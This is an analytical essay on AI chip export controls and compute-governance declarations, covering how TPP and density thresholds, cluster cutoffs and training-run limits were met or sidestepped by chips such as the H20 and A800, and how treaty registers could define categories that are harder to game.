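The bureau wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A hypothetical 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 6,400 has a density of 8. If the maker divides it into four, each piece has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so the rule still covers it. Dividing it into five puts each piece outside the rule, with a TPP of 1,280, but the buyer then has to connect five chips to do the work of one.

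The rule combines the two measures in several steps:

| TPP | Chip for data centres | Chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside if density is below 3.2 | Outside |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside if density is below 1.6 | Outside |
| 4,800 or more | Covered | Covered |

The last column is an exclusion in the sense used for arms registers. It exempts certain high-end gaming chips, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained to its clients. Exporters of some covered chips, including gaming chips above 4,800, could notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence.

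### How close did the new chips come?

The table gives the inputs for the chips discussed here. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory. The H200's speed and memory bandwidth come from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl. The other hardware figures are the commonly quoted ones. Those for the H20 and the RTX 4090D are less certain, so the margins for these two chips are approximate.

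| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090D | 294 | 4,704 | 609 | 7.7 | No dedicated links | 1,000 |
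| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

RTTNews reported that Nvidia developed the H20 specifically for the Chinese market. The chip's total processing performance is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400, a gap of two trillion operations a second, and its performance density is 9 percent below the limit of 3.2.

To stay within the limits with a performance above 2,400, a data-centre chip on a single piece of silicon would have needed a density below 1.6, and therefore an area of more than 1,500 mm². Chip factories cannot normally print a piece much larger than 850 mm², so the practical ceiling was just under 2,400, and only a chip larger than 750 mm² could reach it. The H20 reaches nearly 99 percent of that ceiling.

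The H20 stays under the density limit because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the processing capacity switched off, and the idle area lowers its density. A 400 mm² chip with the same performance would have a density of 5.9 and need a licence. The rules no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia was able to give the H20 links as fast as the H100's. The A800 has high processing performance and slow links, and the H20 has the reverse, because in each case the designers cut what the rule at the time measured.

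The RTX 4090D is a gaming card with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,700, 2 percent below the limit for the exclusion. The ordinary RTX 4090, at about 5,280, is too powerful to qualify. The 4090D's performance density would bring a data-centre chip under the rule, so the card is exempt only if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Buyers can still put gaming cards in servers, although the cards are awkward to combine because they have little memory and no dedicated links. Because the definition depends partly on how the seller markets the chip, relabelling is easier than under a purely numerical test.

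### Why memory bandwidth stayed out

To write one token, a language model has to read essentially all its parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Dividing the memory bandwidth by that size gives the most tokens a chip can write each second for a single user:

$$\frac{4{,}000}{70} \approx 57 \text{ on the H20} \qquad \frac{3{,}350}{70} \approx 48 \text{ on the H100}$$

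So the H20 is faster at this task, though its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's. Reading a prompt depends instead on processing speed, because the chip can handle many tokens each time it reads the parameters. At full 8-bit speed, the H100 would read a 10,000-token prompt in about 0.7 seconds and the H20 in about 4.7. Training also depends on processing speed. An operator can also serve many users at once with each pass through the parameters, and on these figures the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44 users. The calculation leaves out the memory each conversation takes up, but it shows why a single number is not enough to rank the two chips.

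The 2022 rule explicitly excluded memory by counting only data going to chips "other than volatile memories", the type of memory AI chips use while they work. The 2023 revision came under a heading about chips "for AI training", and processing speed is a sensible thing to limit if the aim is to slow the training of large models. Leaving out memory mattered more as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning spread, because both require models to generate a lot of text. The gap looks more like one that new technology widened than one that Nvidia talked the government into, though the H20 fits it very well.

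### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls. Designing a chip to meet one limit is risky when the government can add another. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the government cleared the H20 for the Chinese market again about half a year before it cleared the much faster H200.

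President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set new limits for exports to China and Macau, with TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its main memory, which the earlier tests had not measured. Chips below both limits still need a license, but officials now judge each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

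The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl puts the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800, 1 percent below the limit. Unlike the H20, the MI325X was not designed to fit under the limit, because it was already on the market and the drafters evidently set the limit just above it. A chip's closeness to a threshold is therefore weak evidence of redesign unless the threshold came first.

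Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for a licence. Sales must not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity the maker ships to US customers. The Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the country.

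Few chips seem to have reached mainland users. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s but had earned no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them there.

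According to Reuters figures cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery of the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

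These figures are hard to reconcile. If all 600,000 chips were part of the $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each, but such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Most of them must have been sold in another quarter or remained unsold, unless the reported number is too high.

The chips in Hong Kong would also cause problems for a register. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a record of exports to China could include all 600,000, but a count of chips in use in Chinese data centres would leave them out. The CFE Treaty dealt with the same problem by excluding weapons awaiting export.

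### Obeying the line or defeating it

Nvidia's defenders can say that the government chose its limits knowingly and the company respected them. The Bureau of Industry and Security described a "calibrated approach" meant to protect security without undercutting American technology leadership. If the aim is to keep Chinese buyers a certain distance behind, a chip just below the limit is what the rule permits. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports similar thinking behind the H200 decision. Officials apparently concluded that selling the H200 while holding back the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips could slow China's efforts to build its own chips.

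Critics can quote the same agency, which described the density measure as a way "to prevent technical workarounds". That wording suggests officials did not want such products on the market. They also changed the test about a year after introducing it, and later required licences for a chip that passed the revised test.

The case against the A800 is strong. The 2022 rule was meant to limit China's ability to train advanced models, but the A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance. Nvidia broke no rule, yet the chip defeated much of the rule's purpose, as officials effectively admitted when they dropped the condition on links. The H20, by contrast, had 85 percent less processing performance than the H100. A Chinese laboratory would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in training, so the limit achieved much of its purpose. It failed to restrict other uses, but nobody had set out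 to limit those. The RTX 4090D is the critics' weakest example, because the drafters had decided to spare gaming cards up to a cutoff of 4,800.

This argument matters less for a declaration than for an export control. A licensing office that doesn't restrict the H20 can still learn how many Nvidia sells. But if a declaration between states defined AI chips by the 2023 limits, a government with 100,000 H20s could lawfully report none of them.

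### One stock and two totals

Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100 equivalents", so that they can add old and new models together. Each type *i* gets a weight according to some specification *s*:

$$E = \sum_i n_i \cdot \frac{s_i}{s_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips and *E* is the total. The result depends on which specification the analyst picks. The stock below is invented.

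| Chip | Number | H100 equivalents by TPP | H100 equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,328 |
| A100 | 20,000 | 6,306 | 11,940 |
| H20 | 100,000 | 14,957 | 119,403 |
| Total | 140,000 | 41,263 | 155,671 |

One government could truthfully declare about 41,000 H100 equivalents by TPP, and another with the same chips could declare almost 156,000 by memory. If the first government also left out the H20s because they fall below the 2023 limits, its total would drop to about 26,000. The TPP column is a better guide to how fast the country could train a new model, while the memory column is a better guide to how many users it could serve. A reader who sees only the total can't tell which measure was used.

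Neither column would change if the government replaced its 20,000 A100s with A800s. The conversion to H100 equivalents ignores the A800's slower links, which were the only difference between the two chips under the 2022 rule. It also ignores how the chips are arranged. Ten thousand H100s count as 10,000 equivalents whether they are in one building with a fast network, where they can train a large model together, or spread across a thousand university departments, where they can't.

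American officials have used TPP totals for some time. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration never enforced, had an exception for smaller exports of up to 26.9 million TPP. The White House equated this to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That works out to 15,824 TPP per chip, almost exactly the H100's figure, so the official unit was in effect an H100 equivalent too. A TPP total at least reflects the difference between an H20 and an H100, which a plain count of chips does not.

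### How large is a cluster?

A declaration could also count clusters, meaning groups of chips that work together, and set a minimum size so that small machine rooms need not report. The newest American rule has such a cutoff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It requires an exporter to get a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to such companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, defines that volume as more than 12 million TPP in total.

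That is the combined maximum performance of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two models count the same, although the H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth. H20s apparently don't count, however many there are, because the rule covers chips on the same control list as before and the H20 falls just short of that list's limits.

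A state could still train a model large enough to declare on a cluster below the cutoff, if it ran the cluster for long enough. A cluster of 757 H100s, which is too small to declare, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about ten months at half its top speed.

Splitting a cluster is the obvious way to stay below the limit. An operator with 700 H100s at each of five sites has about 11 million TPP per site and 55 million in total. If each building were counted separately, the operator would have nothing to report. The American rule therefore combines the TPP of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. This test has the same weakness as the Vienna Document's rule on exercises under a single command, because an outsider can see the buildings but not how the operator runs them.

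On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether officials might count them together. It also suggested they consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how quickly a cluster cutoff gives operators a reason to rearrange their equipment.

Lawyers have also described the cutoff in two ways. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access for "a company" with Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies". If each customer had its own limit, a data centre could serve ten of them with 10 million TPP each and stay below the cutoff. Anyone who borrows the number for a treaty would first have to decide whether it applies to each customer or to all customers combined.

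The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, and the same chips can train a language model the next month. The rule requires a new licence after such a change of use. In a declaration between states, the other side would have to take the stated use largely on trust.

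### Chips that belong to one country and serve another

The early controls mainly covered shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries, which appeared to be allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, because the rule covered exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals contestable, so an earlier rental contract may have been lawful or a breach, depending on how one reads "for an entity".

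A register that counts chips by location would attribute these chips to Malaysia, much as official figures once counted the Black Sea Fleet's tanks as Ukrainian. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. That would be close to a national chip register, but it would show only how many chips are in the country, not who uses them, unless the government also asks for customer lists.

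### Old, ordinary and home-made chips

Any list with a minimum performance leaves out older chips. Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it falls outside the 2023 limits. About eight V100s match the processing performance of one H100, so a state with 100,000 V100s would have the equivalent of about 12,600 H100s and could leave all its V100s out of a declaration based on those limits. V100s use far more electricity than H100s for the same work, which makes this gap expensive to exploit, though perhaps not for a government that already owns the chips.

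Gaming cards raise the same question on a larger scale because people buy so many of them. Measured by TPP, 100,000 RTX 4090Ds equal almost 30,000 H100s. Most gaming cards sit in private homes and will never train a large model, so counting them all would exaggerate a country's capability, but excluding them all would miss those installed in data centres.

Some companies design custom chips for their own use instead of buying from Nvidia or AMD. The American definition handles these chips fairly well because it depends on performance, not on a product's name. The 2022 rule lists graphics processors, tensor processors and application-specific chips among its examples, and also covers analogue designs. A declaration that listed models by name, as the CFE Treaty did, would need an update for every new custom chip. One that relied on sales records would miss these chips, because a company makes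 no sale when it uses its own chips.

Chips that a country makes at home are missing from export records for the same reason. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei has made significant progress with its Ascend 910C, which Chinese companies can use to train and run models, though it remains behind Nvidia's best chips. Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 partly to reduce its dependence on American technology. If that policy succeeds, records of foreign chip sales will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power, much as the UN Register's trade figures miss domestically produced weapons.

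## How can categories be written so that they are harder to game?

Negotiators or officials have already tried remedies for most of the gaps described so far. Each remedy brings more equipment into the count but has a drawback, usually extra paperwork or a new kind of dispute.

### Tests joined by "or"

A category is harder to game if meeting any one of its criteria is enough. The American chip rule of 2022 covered a chip only if it had both high processing performance and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links, and the resulting A800 fell outside the rule. By contrast, the UN Register's warship category covers a vessel if it displaces at least 500 tons or carries long-range missiles or torpedoes, so a small Turkish uncrewed boat qualifies.

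If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the results of two tests, each 1 or 0, the two ways of joining them are

$$T_{\text{and}} = T_1 \cdot T_2 \qquad T_{\text{or}} = 1 - (1-T_1)(1-T_2)$$

A category is harder to game when its two tests are joined by "or" instead of "and", because a designer then has to get around both tests instead of just one. If the drafters chose the tests well, a product that gets around both is hardly worth building. If the 2022 chip rule had used "or" instead of "and", it would have covered the A800 for its processing performance and the H20 for its fast links. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H20 "China-tailored".

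A category that joins its tests with "or" also catches weak items that pass only one, such as a slow chip with fast links. Exemptions, by contrast, should join every condition with "and", as the 1936 naval treaty did in its rule for minor vessels.

### Descriptions and named lists

A numerical threshold cannot account for equipment that its owner can change later, such as the *Mogami* cruisers, whose guns could be replaced. Wording such as "designed, equipped or modified" covers some of these cases, as did the phrase "programmable to have" in the chip rule. To cover clusters, a drafter could write "linked, or able to be linked without new equipment".

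Broad wording does invite disputes. Officials can already disagree about how to classify the UH-60M helicopter and drones that explode. But those disputes at least happen in the open, whereas under a purely numerical test, designers can keep a weapon just below the limit without other governments seeing them do it.

Listing the covered models by name settles most such arguments in advance. The CFE Treaty listed the models that counted and their later versions. To limit the paperwork, the parties photographed one "exemplar" of each type and did not have to photograph versions that looked the same from outside, according to the notes published by the Federation of American Scientists. A list of AI chips could similarly use one specification sheet per chip family.

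Lists become outdated, though. Under the CFE Treaty, a state had to announce a new type only when it entered service with its forces inside the treaty area. An AI developer can use a model internally for months before release, so requiring notice only at release would be too late. The form should require notice when training starts, or when a new chip is first delivered. The body that updates the list also needs a rule for new items while an update is pending, since one objection can delay it. The simplest rule is to count a new item as soon as it fits the general description and keep counting it until the parties agree to remove it, so that an owner who wants it removed has to justify the removal.

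### Exceptions that still appear on the form

The CFE Treaty exempted look-alikes from its limits but still required states to declare them. AI laws tend to combine the two exemptions. For example, a model that serves only an army is exempt from the EU's duties, so it does not appear in the resulting notifications.

A state that won't describe its military computers, its research models, or its chips awaiting export or disposal may still be willing to give the total for each. The CFE Treaty also capped the number of retired weapons a state could exclude, and a cap on each AI exclusion would make a sudden reclassification easier to notice. The drawback is that the other parties learn the size of something the state wanted to keep private.

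### Adding up runs, sites and owners

The easiest way to get under a threshold is to divide the activity it measures. An army can split an exercise between commands, and a cloud customer can split a training run between companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the second practice "compute structuring", after structuring in money laundering, where cash is divided into deposits too small for a bank to report. The remedy is to count together all the runs that contribute to one model, all the sites that work on it, and all the owners under common control.

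A compute threshold for training runs is harder to game if it counts every operation, as the EU and California do. Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They had found that fine-tuning's effect on a language model's general performance became statistically significant at 14.4 percent, where the effect was about 2 percent. Their recommendation is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it creates a second threshold inside the first. A developer could stay under it by fine-tuning with 14 percent of the original compute, and could do so repeatedly unless the rule adds the rounds together.

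They also proposed a correction for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a finished model and goes on training it. This saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute that a new model of the same quality would need. If *C* is the compute used and *s* the share saved, the corrected figure is

$$C' = \frac{C}{1-s}$$

An expanded model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10^24 at the low end of the range and 2.5 × 10^25 at the high end. The EU threshold lies between these two figures, so the parties would argue about *s* every time. It seems better to leave the compute figure unchanged and require the developer to name the parent or teacher model on the form and list that model's total compute next to it.

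If Malaysia declares the chips on its soil and China declares those its companies rent there, the same chips appear twice. Separate columns for location and control prevent double counting and make the overlap a useful check, like comparing an exporter's and an importer's reports of the same tanks. Wezeman got poor results from comparing such reports, which suggests that the check works only if both sides use identical definitions and dates.

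Adding-up rules also depend on connections that outsiders cannot see. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if such methods keep improving. Outsiders would then be unable to calculate the total, even if the rule still defined it correctly.

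### Revision on a fixed date

Reviews of the UN Register take place every few years and usually postpone decisions on the hard cases. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a compute threshold should always include a mechanism for updating it, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

The difficulty is how far a threshold would have to move. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep covering the same abilities, a threshold $T_0$ would have to become, after *t* years,

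$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{3^t}$$

If a cluster threshold of 16 H100 chips were lowered to keep pace with better algorithms, it would fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. With the slower estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, a doubling every nine months, it would reach one chip after three years. No schedule can keep lowering the threshold at these rates for long. Scher and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which is one reason they want to restrict research into better algorithms.

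Even small revisions disrupt existing plans, as they did for the builders of *Ryūjō* and for Nvidia when the United States added the H20 to its controls. But those revisions changed limits and licensing rules. When a threshold only triggers a declaration, lowering it means that owners must declare more items, not scrap them. Negotiators can therefore revise the reporting threshold often and the limit rarely, and announce the dates of both revisions well ahead.

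The default matters as much as the date, because in a group that decides by consensus, one objection is enough to keep the old definition. If the treaty instead set a lower threshold to take effect in, say, 2029 unless all parties agreed to cancel it, no single party could block the change. Governments might well refuse to sign such a clause, but those that signed would make the concession only once, before anyone had a particular weapon or chip to protect.

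### A line for everything else

All these rules leave some equipment out, if only because nobody can describe equipment that does not exist yet. A register can cover the rest with a residual line, where each state reports one number for everything it holds outside the categories.

For the invented armed force used earlier to test the UN Register, the line would read 233 items costing $4,090 million. A foreign reader would learn that nearly half of the money went on equipment the categories don't mention, and could ask about it, though the line wouldn't identify the equipment as tankers, airborne-warning aircraft and air defences.

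The line also changes what an omission means. Suppose an analyst estimates that a country has 300,000 chips, but the country declares 60,000. Under an ordinary form, the analyst can't conclude that the declaration is false, because the rest may fall outside the definitions. If the form asks for all chips, either the estimate is wrong or the declaration is false.

The usefulness of such a total depends on its unit. Two thousand cheap drones would dominate a residual line that counts items, and a stock of H20 chips looks small when measured by processing performance but large when measured by memory. Asking for two totals in different units takes little extra work and makes it harder to pick a flattering unit.

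Governments will object that a residual total can reveal secrets. If a state has only one item outside the categories, rivals can learn its size from the total, and they can infer from a jump from 70,000 chips to 100,000 that the state has a new military computer. States can reduce this risk by rounding the total and by merging all agencies into one figure that only the other parties see. The worry is also partly overstated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that declaring who owns computers is much less sensitive than declaring what the computers do, which can expose a company's models and algorithms. An adversary could use the locations of data centres to choose targets, but a residual total includes no locations, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other even where their nuclear bases were.

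### A declaration form for an invented state

The rules fit on one page:

| Line | What the state enters | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clusters | Every group of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents, with linked sites added together, at home or under national control abroad | Location, owner and user |
| 2. Chips | All chips in those clusters that exceed a limit for processing performance or for memory | Number of each model |
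| 3. Training runs | Every model above 10^25 FLOP over its whole life, released or not | Total compute, parent or teacher model |
| 4. Excluded government use and stocks | Military and intelligence computers; chips awaiting export or disposal | One total of chips and one of training compute for each exclusion |
| 5. Everything else | All remaining chips and training | One total of each |

The invented state controls 300,000 H100 equivalents, measured by processing performance. It has been using a narrower form, which counts only chips that are above a processing limit and are located at civilian sites on its own territory with more than 10,000 H100 equivalents each. The table adds one rule at a time.

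| Rule | What it brings in | H100 equivalents | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow form | Three civilian sites of 20,000 | 60,000 | 20% |
| Memory as an alternative test | About 200,000 H20s at two civilian sites | 30,000 | 30% |
| Linked sites added together | Twelve sites of 5,000 that train models jointly | 60,000 | 50% |
| National control abroad | A company's data centre in a neighbouring country | 40,000 | 63% |
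| Totals for exclusions | 70,000 at the defence ministry, 15,000 awaiting export or disposal | 85,000 | 92% |
| Residual line | Old chips, gaming cards in servers, small sites | 25,000 | 100% |

Reporting the exclusions brings the largest single gain, and it requires only two numbers and no new definition. Even at 100 percent coverage, however, readers see 190,000 H100 equivalents by site and model, and the other 110,000 only as totals.

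How much each rule adds depends on the rest of the form, because an item is declared only if it meets every criterion. If the H20s stood in small linked sites, neither the memory test nor the rule on linked sites would add anything on its own. A government that accepts one rule and resists the other may therefore be conceding very little.

Training runs show a similar pattern. Suppose the state used 6 × 10^26 FLOP for training in a year, and the narrow form covered only released models trained in a single run of more than 10^25 FLOP. Those models account for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 percent of the total. Two sister companies trained another model in twenty stages of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, each below the threshold, and counting the stages as one run raises coverage to 47 percent. Including an unreleased research model of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP raises it to 70 percent, and including the defence ministry's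 total of 10^26 FLOP raises it to 87 percent. The rest is small runs, reported on the residual line.

### Few sites in detail or many in outline?

Officials have limited time, so a form can require a lot of detail about a few large holdings or a little about many small ones. In a hypothetical country, ten sites hold 70 percent of the computing power and 400 sites hold 98 percent. A full entry for one site takes 20 hours of work, while a single number takes one hour.

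| Form | Hours | Coverage | Share described in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites in full | 200 | 70% | 70% |
| 400 sites, one number each | 400 | 98% | None |
| 400 sites in full | 8,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Ten in full, 390 with one number | 590 | 98% | 70% |

The mixed form gets most of the benefit for a small part of the work, and it asks for detail where outsiders can use it. British designers would have had much less reason to suspect the declared tonnage of the *Mogami* class if it had come without the ships' dimensions. The UN Register's request for holdings has the weaknesses of both approaches, since it omits small ships and doesn't ask for details of large ones.

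Small holders can fairly object to a low threshold, because a university with twenty chips poses little danger and has no compliance office. Chip sellers already keep sales records, so they could report such purchases for the university, and the state could include the total in the residual line. Anyone who buys second-hand would still bear some of the burden.

Setting the threshold for declarations lower than the threshold for limits also helps protect the limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests setting the reporting threshold at half the level that matters. A builder who stays just below the limit would then still have to declare the project. To avoid declaring it, the builder would have to keep it below half the limit, or split it up and risk breaking the rule on linked sites.

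### Testing MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement is much more demanding than an arms register, and they accept that the political will for it does not exist. But it contains a full set of definitions, which makes it a good test.

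Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the strictest EU rules begin. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval. Groups of chips with more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be in declared, monitored facilities, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that figure. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that these chips would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

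The definition of a cluster has already been fixed once. An earlier wording, still in Article II on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, measured only processing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could spread thousands of chips over small sites, each below the threshold, and train a model over the internet. Such training was forbidden, but anyone who found one site would have had trouble proving its purpose. The revised text covers a cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in processing power "or accelerator memory", which it puts at 1,280 gigabytes.

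The H20, a chip with modest speed and 96 gigabytes of memory, shows the effect of that "or". The old wording allowed up to 106 of them in one room without registration, and the new wording allows only 13. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training network and requires five times as many sites. Those figures are rough because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, but the change almost certainly increases both the cost and the number of sites.

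The draft closes several other gaps that laws and treaties have left open:

- **Owner and purpose.** The definition of a cluster has no exemption for armies, intelligence agencies or research. Sensitive sites may get lighter inspections, but they must still appear in the register.
- **Surplus stock.** Broken and retired chips count until inspectors certify their destruction.
- **Number format.** A run counts by its actual operations or by their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to shorter numbers does not reduce the total.
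- **Splitting.** Chips form a networked cluster if they stand together, share fast connections or work on the same task. States may not break up a cluster to escape the definition.

The largest remaining gap is that the draft asks for no total of the chips outside covered clusters. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would hold 16,000, and none would appear in the register. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain outside these clusters and ask states to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales. Adding a line to the declaration for the total number of these chips would give others a figure they could check.

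The threshold also matches an ordinary purchase. Manufacturers sell H100s in servers of eight, so two servers hold exactly 16 chips and do not exceed the limit. If many small owners report having two servers, nobody will be able to tell which owners are being cautious and which are evading the rule.

The draft has no explicit rule for adding up the compute used in successive training runs on one model. At the speeds the drafters assume, 16 H100s could give an existing model twenty rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP in a little over four months. Each round is below the threshold for approval, but together they come to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold at which further training is banned. Other parties would object that this is one run split into twenty, and the definition's mention of "iterative self-play or curriculum training" supports that reading. A sentence on cumulative totals, like the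 EU's, would settle the question.

The draft treats training a small model on a larger one's answers similarly. It counts only the compute used to adjust a model's own parameters, so the small model's total excludes compute used for the larger model or for producing synthetic data. For runs above 10^22, this matters less than it would in the EU, because inspectors see the code and data beforehand and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list.

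The coalition's technical body may also authorise exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and anything else its director considers safe, even above the ban's threshold. Either leading power can veto an exception, and the body would know about each one, but there is no limit on their number or size.

The drafters leave the exact meaning of "AI chip" to an annex and include hardware that an owner could "effectively" repurpose. Under that wording, 54 RTX 4090D gaming cards in one building exceed both the processing and the memory limit. A large internet café could therefore count as a covered cluster, which presumably nobody wants. The annex would have to exclude the café without also excluding a laboratory that buys the same cards.

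The arrangements for revision are better than the UN's. The director can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the ruling council confirms it. The council starts with two members, each with a veto. If each member had a 5 percent chance of objecting, a change would pass 90 percent of the time, against 29 percent in a group of 24 with the same rule. But the default still favours the old threshold, and the two members with vetoes are the ones whose holdings matter most.

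### Where wording needs outside evidence

A government that is willing to lie can do so however well the categories are defined. Better definitions remove its excuses, but they make the lie easier to find only if someone can check the declaration against another source.

For the number of chips in a country, the comparison is a simple balance:

$$\text{Stock now} = \text{earlier stock} + \text{made} + \text{imported} - \text{exported} - \text{destroyed}$$

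Suppose sales records put the invented state's stock at 300,000 H100 equivalents, give or take 10 percent. If it conceals the defence ministry's 70,000, its declared total will be 23 percent below that estimate and the others will notice. Concealing only 20,000 would leave a gap of about 7 percent, which is within the margin of error.

Outside data show who owns chips much better than they show where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports Epoch AI figures on the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Public sources traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but a search for large data centres traced only 15 percent to a facility. That search did not look for small sites, so a determined effort would find more. Still, the figures suggest that outsiders can check a national total, including a residual line, more easily than a list of sites.

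According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. All twelve of the invented state's linked sites are below that level. Scher and colleagues expect states to have clusters of more than 1,000 H100s under monitoring within ten days, but allow two years to find those with 16 to 100. Their agreement still requires a complete register after 120 days, so the first returns for the smallest clusters would depend on owners coming forward.

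| Point in dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| A chip's speed and memory | Buying one and measuring it |
| How many chips a country owns | Sales and factory records |
| How many chips are in a building | Power use as a first hint, then an inspection |
| Whether two sites work as one | Network records, or inspectors at both |
| How much compute a training run used | Logs, and a rerun of part of the work |
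| Whether a cluster is purely military | Access that few armies would grant |

Drafters can make the distinction between military and commercial clusters matter less by counting military chips toward a total that the treaty caps. A state would then gain little by calling a commercial cluster military, and others could tell how large the military exclusion has become without inspecting the clusters.
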